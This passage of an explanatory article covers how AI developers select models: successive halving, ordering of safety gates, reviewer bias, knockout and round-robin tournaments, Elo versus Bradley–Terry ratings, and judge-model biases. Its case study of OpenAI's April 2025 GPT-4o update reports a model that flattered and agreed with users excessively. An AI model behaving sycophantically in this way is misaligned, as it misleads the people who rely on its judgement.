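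Two other measures predicted the final result much better. One was the model's loss on worked examples it had not trained on, and the other was the share of problems it solved at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so it can improve a model that solves a problem only occasionally. A test that allows one attempt per problem will often miss this potential.

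In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) had earlier found similar reversals when combining models after training. Weight averaging merges several checkpoints into one model by averaging their weights, and ensembling averages the predictions of separate models. The researchers described the usual practice as picking the best individual checkpoints and then combining them, but showed that those checkpoints may not be the best ones to combine.

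In one experiment, researchers trained image classifiers on data with about 40% wrong labels. Individual models made the fewest errors after about five passes through the data. With both weight averaging and ensembling, the best result came after about 60 passes. Between passes 5 and 50, the individual models got worse while the weight-averaged model improved. A developer who stopped training when individual models scored best would have missed the best combined result.

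To address this, the researchers combined first and compared afterwards. On satellite images, this reduced the error rate by about 4 points compared with the usual practice. On a dataset for training language models to follow instructions, it made the gain on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, more than 1.5 times as large. The reversals were strongest on noisy data, so they may matter less when the training data is clean.

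### Successive halving as the best case for elimination

Elimination works best when the developer uses the tests it saves to evaluate the survivors more thoroughly. *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced a simple procedure for this, now called sequential or successive halving. The developer divides the testing budget equally among several rounds. In each round, it gives every remaining candidate the same number of tests and drops the worse half, so each survivor gets twice as many tests in the next round. This continues until one candidate remains.

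With 16 checkpoints and a budget of 32,000 answers, halving uses four rounds of 8,000 answers. All 16 checkpoints answer 500 questions each, the best eight answer 1,000, the best four answer 2,000 and the last two answer 4,000. An equal split would give each checkpoint 2,000. Halving therefore tests the finalists most thoroughly, and the choice between them is often the closest. The first cut still relies on a weak test, but it keeps eight checkpoints instead of four. At a reliability of 0.2, the best checkpoint survives it about 80% of the time, by the same approximation as before.

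Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, give the original guarantee. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the chance of ending with anything but the best candidate is at most

exp(−*T*/*H*)

where *T* is the total number of tests and *H* is the largest value of *i*/Δ*ᵢ*² among the rivals. Here Δ*ᵢ* is the gap between the best candidate and the *i*th best, measured relative to the noise in a single test. More testing makes a mistake exponentially less likely, but halving all the gaps quadruples the testing required.

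When the candidates are close, the guarantee may be meaningless. If the best of 16 checkpoints leads all the others by 2 points on right-or-wrong questions, the guarantee starts to be useful at around 10,000 answers, ignoring the factors left out above. With a lead of 1 point, it takes around 40,000, which is more than the whole budget in the example.

Zhao and colleagues also proved a bound on the chance of ending with a candidate that is worse than the best by more than a chosen margin. This chance is lower when many candidates are nearly as good as the best. For checkpoints from the same training run, finding one of these is often a more sensible aim than finding the best, which may be only slightly better than several others.

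Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied the same procedure to training itself, giving the survivors more training instead of more questions. Suppose that after *t* steps, every candidate's loss is within *γ*(*t*) of its final value. If two candidates' final losses differ by *d*, the candidates must be in the right order once *γ*(*t*) is less than *d*/2, because their remaining errors then add up to less than *d*.

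Let *tᵢ* be the number of steps needed to separate the *i*th-best candidate from the best in this way. With *n* candidates, successive halving is certain to find the best one if the total budget exceeds

2 log₂*n* × the largest value of *i*(1 + *tᵢ*)

rounding the logarithm up to a whole number. Suppose there are 64 candidates and it takes 1,000 steps to separate the best from its closest rival, but only ten to separate it from each of the others. A budget of about 24,000 steps is then enough for halving. Training all 64 candidates equally could take 64,000. In their experiments, Jamieson and Talwalkar typically reached similar accuracy about ten times faster than with standard methods.

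The guarantee assumes that each candidate's loss settles towards a final value and that the procedure's choices don't affect the losses. A team that adjusts the survivors between rounds breaks the second assumption. Developers also rarely know how quickly the losses will settle, and a curve that looks flat may still fall later. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that, without this knowledge, one can never rule a candidate out or confirm that the winner is the best. If the curves cross only in the final decay, a safe comparison may require nearly complete training runs.

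The early score that works best can also depend on the task and the length of training. In *A Systematic Study on Early Stopping Metrics in HPO*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested successive halving and a variant on small neural networks. They compared cuts based on training loss, the error on data the model learns from, with cuts based on the more usual validation loss. In a search for image-recognition networks, using training loss produced final models that were 0.72 points more accurate on average. On two other datasets, training loss worked better when the longest runs were 9 or 15 passes through the data, but validation loss worked better at 30 or 45. The longer runs also used gentler cuts, so it's hard to say which change caused the reversal.

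A selection process can stop testing a candidate without ruling it out. *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026) analyzes a version of halving in which an eliminated candidate gets no further tests but can still win if the survivors' later results are poor.

### What the survivors look like

The survivors' scores are too high on average, for the same reason a winner's score is. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* calculates how this inflation grows when all the models are equally good and each score is a running total of correct answers. Luck raises the leader's total by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of questions. On a long test, the first quarter of the questions therefore produces half of the final inflation, and the first 1% produces a tenth.

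This rule applies to the number of correct answers, not to percentages. After 500 questions of a 2,000-question test, the leader's score is inflated by half as many correct answers as it will be at the end, but by twice as many percentage points. An early cut therefore relies on percentages that are more inflated than the final ones would be.

As with the Arena's old votes, some of this luck remains if the developer keeps the early answers in the score. Suppose 16 models all have a true success rate of 70%, and a developer tests each on a separate set of 500 questions and keeps the four with the highest scores. Those scores will be about 2.5 points too high on average. If each survivor then answers 1,500 more questions and the developer pools all 2,000 answers, about 0.6 points of inflation remain. This inflation does little harm when the developer compares the survivors with each other,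 since they all went through the same cut, but it gives them an unearned advantage over an incumbent that did not.

A cut also makes the early score a worse guide to quality among the survivors. In the example with a reliability of 0.2, the score explains 20% of the variation in true quality among the original 16 checkpoints, but only about 6% among the four survivors. The survivors all have high scores, so their scores vary less and explain less of the variation in quality. Statisticians call this range restriction, and it affects good tests too. At a reliability of 0.8, the share falls from 80% to about 50%.

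Range restriction can lead a developer to throw away a useful test. To check whether a cheap benchmark predicts the results of an expensive review, the developer needs both scores for each candidate, but only the survivors reached the review. Among them, the benchmark may look almost useless even if it was good at removing weak candidates. To see how well it works across the whole pool, the developer would also have to review some rejected candidates.

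A cut can also create a false trade-off between two good qualities. Suppose coding skill and resistance to harmful requests are unrelated across a large pool of checkpoints, and the developer keeps the quarter with the highest average of the two. A survivor that codes poorly must resist harmful requests well, so the two qualities have a correlation of about −0.6 among the survivors. Even if the correlation were 0.3 in the full pool, it would be about −0.4 among the survivors.

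This is Berkson's paradox, which the physician and statistician Joseph Berkson described in hospital records in 1946. Two unrelated diseases can appear linked among patients because either may bring a person to hospital. In model selection, the paradox arises when strength in one quality can make up for weakness in another. If the developer sets a separate fixed threshold for each quality, two unrelated qualities remain unrelated among the survivors. A developer who sees that its safest finalists are its worst coders should check whether the pattern also appears among the rejected checkpoints before concluding that safety training harms coding.

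## Does the order of the gates change which model passes?

The order makes no difference if every gate has a fixed threshold, nobody alters the candidates between gates, and each candidate would get the same result on a test no matter when it took the test. A candidate then gets through only if it passes every test. This holds even for noisy tests. A good checkpoint that would be unlucky on the safety test drops out whether that test comes first or last.

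Developers often break these conditions. They keep only the best few candidates, repair a model between gates, run out of time, or tell reviewers how the earlier tests went. Any of these can change which model the public gets.

### Relative cuts

Suppose a developer has four checkpoints and can measure them perfectly, so luck plays no part.

| Checkpoint | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 |
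| B | 85 | 80 |
| C | 80 | 95 |
| D | 70 | 90 |

If the developer keeps the two most capable checkpoints, A and B, and then picks the safer one, it releases B. If it keeps the two safest, C and D, and then picks the more capable one, it releases C. With fixed thresholds of 75 on both measures, B and C would pass in either order, though the developer would still have to choose between them.

The effect of the order depends on how many checkpoints the first gate keeps, so putting the safety test first isn't necessarily best.

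| First cut keeps | Capability first, then the safest | Safety first, then the most capable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | C |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | C | A |

The more candidates the first test eliminates, the more it determines which model is released. When it removes only the worst checkpoint, the choice depends mostly on the second test, so running the safety test first leads to a less safe release than running it second. *Choice by Rejection* (2021) analyzes this kind of shortlisting, in which a decision-maker discards the worst options on one criterion and then picks the best of the rest on another.

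A checkpoint can also affect which model is released even if it isn't released itself. If the developer had never trained A, a cut to the two most capable checkpoints would have kept B and C, and the developer would have released C, the safer of the two. With A included, the cut keeps A and B, and the developer releases B because A is less safe. Training an extra checkpoint that is capable but unsafe could therefore lead a developer to release a less safe model, even though it rejects the new one.

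Fixed thresholds avoid this problem. *Approval-Based Shortlisting* (Lackner and Maly, 2020) compared eleven rules for drawing up shortlists from votes, as award juries do. Only the fixed threshold made each candidate's success independent of who else was in the pool. A similar rule, which passes every candidate above a set fraction of the top score, failed because a single very strong candidate raises the cutoff for all the others.

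With some relative cuts, improving can even make a candidate lose. In an example from *Normative properties of multi-criteria choice procedures and their superposition* (2016), eight voters rank four options, here called W, X, Y and Z. The first stage removes any option that loses a majority vote to a rival, and the second picks the option with the most first places. At first all four survive, and W wins with three first places. Then one voter moves W up one place, above Z. W now beats Z by a majority, so Z is removed. The two voters who had ranked Z first both had X second, so their first places go to X, which beats W four to three.

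### Repairs between gates

A developer may retrain a model that fails a gate, and the changes that help it pass one test can make it fail another that it had already passed. In *Sequential Strategic Screening*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2023) studied this problem for people, such as job applicants, who adjust to each test in turn. Once applicants have passed a test, they can forget about it and prepare only for the next.

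One of their numerical examples can also describe an AI model. Suppose the model has two adjustable qualities, caution and helpfulness, which both start at 0. It passes the safety test if

4 × caution − 3 × helpfulness ≥ 1

so a more helpful model also needs to be more cautious. It passes the usefulness test if its helpfulness is at least 1. The cost of retraining is the straight-line distance the model moves.

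To pass both tests at once, the model has to reach 1 on both qualities, which takes √2, or about 1.41, units of effort. If the safety test comes first, the developer can raise caution to 0.25 to pass it, then raise helpfulness to 1 to pass the usefulness test, for a total of only 1.25 units. But the finished model scores −2 on the safety formula, so it would fail the safety test if it were tested again.

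This shortcut doesn't work if the usefulness test comes first. The easiest option is then to satisfy both tests at once, which takes 1.41 units of effort. A developer limited to 1.3 units could get this model through only if the usefulness test came second.

Cohen and colleagues assume that the changes don't make an applicant better qualified, whereas retraining may improve a model. They also found that an organization can tighten its tests enough to stop every unqualified applicant, and that separate tests in sequence can then work better than one combined test. A simpler defence is for a developer to repeat the earlier tests on the final version, though repeated testing has its own problems.

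### Why expensive safety tests come last

Even when the order doesn't affect who passes, it affects the cost, because a candidate that fails one test doesn't need to take the rest. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reviews the mathematics of this saving. If the tests are independent and a candidate must pass them all, the average cost is lowest when the tests are run in increasing order of cost divided by the probability of rejecting a candidate. This result dates from 1972 and has since appeared in several fields under names such as "pipelined filter ordering" and "satisficing search", the latter point according to *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* (2011).

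Suppose two tests have costs *c*₁ and *c*₂ and rejection probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂. Running test 1 first costs *c*₁ + (1 − *q*₁)*c*₂ on average, and running test 2 first costs *c*₂ + (1 − *q*₂)*c*₁. Running test 1 first is cheaper exactly when *c*₁/*q*₁ is smaller than *c*₂/*q*₂. In a longer sequence, swapping any two neighbouring tests saves money if the one with the higher ratio comes first.

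| Test | Cost in days | Chance of rejection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| Safety evaluation | 4 | 25% | 16 |
| Outside review | 10 | 10% | 100 |

Testing takes an average of 6.75 days per candidate in this order and 14.3 days in the reverse order. About 34% of candidates pass either way. A longer test should sometimes come before a shorter one. If the outside review rejected 80% of candidates, its ratio would fall to 12.5 and it should come before the safety evaluation, even though it takes more than twice as long.

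Thorough safety tests are usually expensive. If they also reject few candidates, the rule puts them last for both reasons. In the example, only three candidates in eight reach the outside review. If the developer also makes a relative cut beforehand, only one candidate may remain, and the review can then only delay or stop the launch.

The last test is also the first to lose time when there is a deadline. A model that passes everything in the example needs 15 days of testing. If the launch is 12 days away, the outside review gets seven of its ten days, and if it finds a serious problem on the last day, there is no time to test a replacement. In the reverse order, the review would get all ten days, the safety evaluation only two, and the benchmarks none. Apollo Research's three days with GPT-6 Astra fit this pattern, though the short access may have had other causes.

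The rule can also lead a developer to put a review in the wrong place. It requires the review's rejection rate across all candidates, but if only finalists reach the review, the developer sees only their rejection rate. That rate is probably lower, because earlier tests have removed some of the worst models. A developer who uses the finalists' rate will underestimate the share of all candidates the review would reject, and will keep the review late in the sequence.

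In that case the tests are no longer independent, and the simple rule may not give the lowest-cost order. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order is then NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. However, one method always finds an order that costs at most four times the minimum.

More importantly, the rule counts only the cost of testing. It leaves out the harm an unfit model might do after release, or inside the company while it waits for its safety review. OpenAI's decision to require alignment evaluations before employees could use Astra widely makes sense because of the risk inside the company, even if a cheaper sequence was available.

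### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of a release process passing the wrong model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each, it typically tested many small changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result.

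The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

The combined model generally scored well on OpenAI's automatic evaluations, including those of behavior, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk.

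*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes the order of the gates. Engineers created many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. They then tested these on some of ChatGPT's users. A version known internally as HH was the clear winner. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back every day.

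The last check was a hands-on trial, or "vibe check", by the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the reporters that HH had felt off. OpenAI also says some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

OpenAI chose to launch the model, giving the good results from users more weight than the testers' impressions. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

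On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce its sycophancy. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, was also sycophantic, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and changed its process. It began adding sycophancy tests and promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the user trial looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, give hands-on testing more weight, improve its evaluations and user trials, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

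Most of this failure had little to do with order. A good sycophancy test with a fixed threshold could have stopped HH at any point in the sequence, and reordering the other tests would not have replaced it. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Moving the vibe check would not have helped either if OpenAI was prepared to overrule it. The company's promise to let behavior problems block a launch addresses this more directly than a new order would.

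The order may still have made the mistake more likely. The user trial was a relative cut, and if users like flattery, choosing their favorite from a handful of versions tends to select a flattering one. HH was already the front-runner when testers did the vibe check. If they had examined all these versions before the user trial, they might have removed HH and left a less sycophantic version to win. But the versions came from similar recipes, and neither account describes how the others behaved, so the others may have been just as sycophantic.

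### Do earlier results sway later reviewers?

When OpenAI's decision-makers weighed the testers' doubts about HH, they already knew that users liked it. Experiments in other fields suggest that this kind of knowledge can affect a reviewer's judgement, although none of the experiments described here involved reviewing AI models.

The closest parallel comes from medicine. In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, Elmore and colleagues (2022) had specialists examine the same 18 skin biopsies in two phases, sometimes with another doctor's diagnosis attached. Compared with when they saw no earlier diagnosis, the specialists were 52% more likely to switch to a more severe diagnosis if the earlier one was more severe than their own first reading, and 38% more likely to switch to a less severe one if it was less severe. The earlier diagnoses led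 some doctors to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. According to Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022), the effect was similar among doctors who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all.

Reviewers can judge a piece of work more harshly just because they know someone else rejected it. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) asked 133 novice reviewers to assess 19 machine-learning papers and told some of them that the paper they were reviewing had been rejected before and resubmitted. Those reviewers scored the papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% interval 0.24 to 1.30). More experienced reviewers might react differently.

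Reviewers may respond more strongly to lower scores from other reviewers than to higher ones. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021), 369 experts scored proposals for medical research, and most of them then saw made-up scores attributed to other reviewers. Compared with experts who saw scores close to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. Part of this difference may come from the design, because experts who had given very high or very low scores could be shown scores that differed from theirs in only one direction. Among experts who had given middling scores, the decrease was 0.63 points and the increase was 0.56.

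Other trials found no such effect. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, investigated whether reviewers stick too closely to their own first scores, a bias known as anchoring. They gave some of their 108 participants a paper in which an animated chart had apparently frozen, making its results look much weaker than they were. After scoring the paper, these reviewers saw the working chart and could revise their scores. Their revised scores were no lower than those of reviewers who had seen the working chart from the start. Liu and colleagues also mention an earlier trial at a machine-learning conference that found no herding in reviewers' discussions.

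The results are compatible, because Liu and colleagues gave reviewers a clear reason to abandon their own earlier view, while the doctors and grant reviewers were responding to someone else's verdict. A safety reviewer who knows that a model has passed every earlier gate is more like the doctors and grant reviewers.

A reviewer can reasonably take earlier results into account, since they are evidence about the model. This becomes a problem when a developer treats the reviewer's verdict as independent. Suppose two gates each pass an unfit model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, such a model passes both 4% of the time. If knowing about the first pass raises the second reviewer's error rate to 30%, the model passes both 6% of the time, but the developer may still believe the figure is 4%.

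This makes the order matter even with fixed thresholds, because a benchmark score can influence a human reviewer but a reviewer can't influence an automatic benchmark. A developer could put the human review first, but that would mean paying for reviews of many weak candidates. It would be cheaper to keep the usual order and hide the earlier results until the reviewers have recorded their verdicts. Elmore and colleagues recommend the same for medical second opinions.

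## Do head-to-head tournaments pick the best model?

Some qualities, such as tone or clarity, can't be checked against an answer key, and reviewers often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to score each one. Developers therefore compare candidates head to head, with a person or another model as the judge. A match is one or more of these comparisons, and the candidate that wins most of them wins the match. With more than two candidates, the winner can depend on which ones the developer matches and how it combines the results.

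### Knockout, round-robin and Swiss

In a knockout, the organizer draws the entrants into pairs, and only the winner of each match goes on to the next round. Eight entrants need three rounds and seven matches. In a round-robin, every entrant plays every other, which takes 28 matches for eight entrants, and the one with the most wins comes first. A Swiss tournament eliminates nobody and has a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the organizer pairs entrants that have similar records and have not met before. Three rounds with eight entrants take 12 matches.

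A single loss eliminates a model from a knockout tournament, so luck has a large effect when matches are short. Suppose the best of eight models wins 60% of single comparisons against any of the others. If each match is one comparison, the model has to win three in a row, and its chance of winning the tournament is 0.6³, or 21.6%, compared with 12.5% if the winner were drawn at random.

Longer matches raise the best model's chance of winning the tournament. The chance rises only to 27% with best-of-three matches and to 43% with best-of-11 matches. If each match consists of 101 comparisons on different prompts, the best model wins a match about 98% of the time and the tournament about 94% of the time. Even 101 comparisons may be too few when the candidates are close. A model that wins 55% of single comparisons, which is plausible for the best of several late checkpoints, would win the tournament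 about 60% of the time.

### Which format finds the best entrant most often?

*Three Prominent Tournament Formats* (Ryvkin and Ortmann, 2006) calculates how often the best entrant wins. In its model, each entrant has a fixed ability, its performance in a match is that ability plus a random error, and the better performance wins. The table gives the results when abilities and errors are normally distributed with the same spread.

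| Entrants | Best wins knockout | Knockout matches | Best wins round-robin | Round-robin matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 3 | 60% | 6 |
| 8 | 50% | 7 | 55% | 28 |
| 16 | 42% | 15 | 55% | 120 |
| 128 | 30% | 127 | 68% | 8,128 |

Tournaments also pick the best entrant more often when a few entrants are far better than the rest. With 16 entrants, the best one won 54% of knockouts and 68% of round-robins in that case, compared with 31% and 40% when abilities were evenly spread.

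The round-robin does better in most of these cases, but it uses many more matches. A developer with a fixed number of comparisons could use them for longer knockout matches instead. Suppose the seven weaker of the eight models are equally good. The knockout with 101 comparisons per match uses 707 comparisons and finds the best model about 94% of the time. A round-robin with 25 comparisons per pair uses 700 and finds it about 90% of the time, by a normal approximation. Three-quarters of the round-robin's comparisons are between two weaker models, while the knockout soon drops most of those models. The developer could also make the later matches longer, as successive halving does.

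The answer changes if the developer wants to rank all the candidates. Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2022), in *The efficacy of tournament designs*, simulated tournaments with 32 entrants and compared formats with equal numbers of matches. A five-round Swiss tournament put fewer pairs in the wrong order than a knockout did in 56% to 94% of cases, depending on how unequal the entrants were. The two formats were about equally good at picking the best entrant, but that comparison favors the Swiss format. The knockout needed only 31 matches to find its winner, and the other 49 of its 80 matches were played by eliminated entrants to decide the lower places.

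Playing every knockout match three times reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs by less than 8%, so Sziklai and colleagues considered it wasteful. The example above also showed only a small gain from best of three. AI developers can often run 101 games per match, which sports organizers can rarely do.

Many sports hold a group stage followed by a knockout. *A numerical study of designs for sporting contests* (Scarf, Mat Yusof and Bilbao, 2009) proposed ways to measure how well such designs work. According to Sziklai and colleagues, the study found that group rounds bring the final order closer to the entrants' pre-tournament ranking but require more matches.

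### Turning results into ratings

Counting wins is fair in a round-robin, because everyone faces the same opponents. In a Swiss tournament or on Chatbot Arena, some models face harder opponents than others, and a rating has to allow for this. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each model *i* a rating *Rᵢ* and assumes that the chance of *i* beating *j* depends only on the difference between their ratings:

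*pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*Rⱼ* − *Rᵢ*)/400))

On this scale, a lead of 70 points means winning 60% of comparisons, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%. To fit the model, a program searches for the ratings that make the recorded results most likely. If *wᵢⱼ* is the number of times *i* beat *j*, the program maximizes the product of *pᵢⱼ* raised to the power *wᵢⱼ* over all ordered pairs. This product depends on the results only through the win counts, so the order of the matches doesn't affect the ratings.

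The Elo system, which chess organizations adopted in the 1960s, uses the same formula for *pᵢⱼ* but updates the ratings after every match:

new rating = old rating + *k* × (result − *pᵢⱼ*)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *k* sets how far one match can move a rating. Each update starts from the ratings that earlier matches produced, so the order of the matches can affect the final ratings.

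Suppose models A and B start with equal Elo ratings, *k* is 32, and each wins ten of their 20 comparisons. If A wins the first ten and B the last ten, B finishes about 130 points ahead, implying it would win 68% of future comparisons. In the reverse order, A would finish 130 points ahead. A Bradley–Terry fit rates them equal in both cases. Elo counts recent results more heavily, which makes sense for chess players because their strength changes over the years. A checkpoint's weights stay fixed, so its early results are as informative as its later ones.

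Early studies of language model rankings found this problem in practice. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) showed that Elo rankings from a single match order were unstable when models were nearly equal, and that averaging over many orders made them much more stable. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compared rating methods on 244,978 Chatbot Arena contests between 57 models. When one model had won most of its contests against a second, and the second had won most of its contests against a third, Bradley–Terry ranked the three in that order 77% of the time and Elo did so 68% of the time.

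Elo predicted contests the researchers held back better than Bradley–Terry did, with an accuracy score of 0.90 out of 1 against 0.82. Daynauth and colleagues attribute this to the uneven data, since some models had over 30,000 contests and others under 1,000, and Bradley–Terry overrated some models that won most of theirs. The two methods scored the same on a smaller dataset with similar numbers of contests per model.

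Newer tournaments often use a running score to choose the next opponents and a Bradley–Terry fit for the final ranking. *HumorRank* (2026) does this to compare how funny models are. *TextCraft* (2026) has models play a strategy game against each other, so it needs no judge. It ran a ten-round Swiss tournament of 900 games and rated the models with Bradley–Terry. GPT-6 Astra won 96 of its 100 games and finished clearly first. GPT-5.6 Sol won 49 games and GLM 5.3 won 50, but Sol received the higher rating because it had faced stronger opponents. The 95% intervals for Sol and GLM overlapped widely, so the tournament did not settle which was better.

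### How much depends on the draw?

In a knockout tournament, a model's chance of winning depends on when it can meet its strongest rival. Suppose the best of eight models beats the second best in 55% of matches and each of the others in 80%, and the second best also beats each of the others in 80%. The best model wins the tournament 35% of the time if the two meet in the first round, 38% if they can meet only in the second, and 41% if they can meet only in the final. The later they can meet, the more likely it is that another model has already eliminated the rival.

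The draw has an even larger effect on who comes second. Even if the better model always won, the second-best of eight would reach the final only when the draw put it in the opposite half from the best, which happens four times in seven. A developer choosing two models for a thorough safety review shouldn't simply take the two knockout finalists.

Sports organizers often use seeding, which places the entrants they think are strongest far apart. Sziklai and colleagues found that seeding improved their accuracy measures by up to 10% if the organizer already knew the true ranking, but by at most 3% with realistic information.

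The draw alone can decide which of four models wins a knockout tournament, for example when A always beats B, B always beats C, C always beats A, and all three always beat D.

| First-round matches | Winners | Final |
|---|---|---|
| A–D and B–C | A and B | A wins |
| B–D and A–C | B and C | B wins |
| C–D and A–B | C and A | C wins |

Whichever of A, B and C plays D in the first round wins the tournament. In a round-robin, the three would tie with two wins each, and the developer would see that the results did not favor any one of them.

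An organizer who knew every result in advance could therefore choose a bracket to suit a favorite. Vassilevska Williams (2010), in *Fixing a Tournament*, found several conditions that guarantee such a bracket exists when the number of entrants, n, is a power of two. One is that the favorite would come first or joint first in a round-robin. Another is that the favorite beats at least n/2 rivals and, for each rival it loses to, beats another entrant that beats that rival.

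The first of those conditions can't be relaxed, even by one win. Suppose the favorite among eight models beats only three others, and only one of those three, a helper, can beat the four remaining rivals. For the favorite to win, the rivals would have to lose to the helper or to each other before the helper met the favorite. That would require all five to be in the same half of the bracket, which has only four places, so the favorite can't win.

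Some weak entrants can still win with the right bracket. Vassilevska Williams showed that an entrant that beats very few others can win if each rival that beats it loses to enough of the entrants it beats. *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?* (Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams, 2016) considers fields in which stronger entrants usually win but upsets happen with a small probability. In a large field of *n* entrants, an upset rate proportional to ln(*n*)/*n* is enough to make it very likely that every entrant, even the weakest, has a bracket it would win.

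Finding a bracket that makes a chosen model win may be difficult. *Fixing Balanced Knockout and Double Elimination Tournaments*, by Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, proves that deciding whether such a bracket exists is NP-complete. The organizer would also need to know the result of every possible match, and a developer who knew that would have no reason to hold a knockout. However, a developer may have seen some preliminary comparisons before setting the bracket, and a random draw prevents the developer from using them to help a favorite.

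### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

A cycle like this can arise even if every judgement is sensible. Suppose a third of the prompts are about coding, a third about writing and a third about maths. From best to worst, the judge ranks the models A, B, C on coding; B, C, A on writing; and C, A, B on maths. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two-thirds of the prompts. No model is best overall until the developer decides how much each kind of prompt should count.

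A judge's preferences can also be inconsistent on a single prompt. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) compared models in four groups of three and counted the instructions on which this happened. The instructions came from AlpacaEval, a varied collection. They used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, showed each pair of answers in both orders, and averaged the verdicts.

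When GPT-4-Turbo compared three models in pairs, its preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) on 4.0% of instructions if the models were far apart in quality, and on 8.5% if all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 21% to 23% of instructions, however close the models were. Tossing a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much more consistent than chance.

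Most of these contradictions disappeared when Xu, Ruis and colleagues combined the results across all the instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, they found no complete cycle among 20 models. The margins were still inconsistent. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons against Claude 3 Opus. If the margins were consistent, GPT-4-Turbo would also have won 68% against Opus, but it won 72%.

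When a developer ranks candidates by how well each does against one baseline model, such as the incumbent, the choice of baseline can change the ranking. Xu, Ruis and colleagues used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models had the same place in any two rankings. Small differences can change the order of closely matched models, so these figures don't show that the rankings differed greatly.

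A round-robin tournament with Bradley–Terry ratings needs no baseline model. After a correction for answer length, its ranking had a 96.4% correlation with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, compared with 95.0% for the standard method, which uses one baseline. The researchers also designed a version that needs fewer matches because each new model plays opponents close to its estimated rating. Adding a model to a list of 20 then takes five matches, and the rankings were nearly as good as those from a full round-robin.

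More comparisons reduce random error, but some cycles may have another cause. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities and radioactive isotopes. In nearly all cases, the choices were more inconsistent than random noise around a single ranking could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. The models were not judging other models' answers, but if judges behave the same way, more comparisons would measure a cycle more precisely without removing it.

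### Does the judge prefer whichever answer comes first?

Many judge models choose an answer partly by its position. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and showed each pair in both orders. The judges tended to favor whichever answer came first, though the effect varied with the language and with the quality they were judging, such as truthfulness or naturalness.

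The direction of the bias varies too. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on pairs of summaries, and all three favored the second one. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the strongest bias. Of the 908 comparisons in which order affected its choice, it picked the second summary both times in 794 and the first both times in one. GPT-4o-mini also favored the second summary, but in a small study, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The bias therefore seems to depend on the task or the instructions as well as the judge, so a developer can't measure it once and subtract it from every later result.

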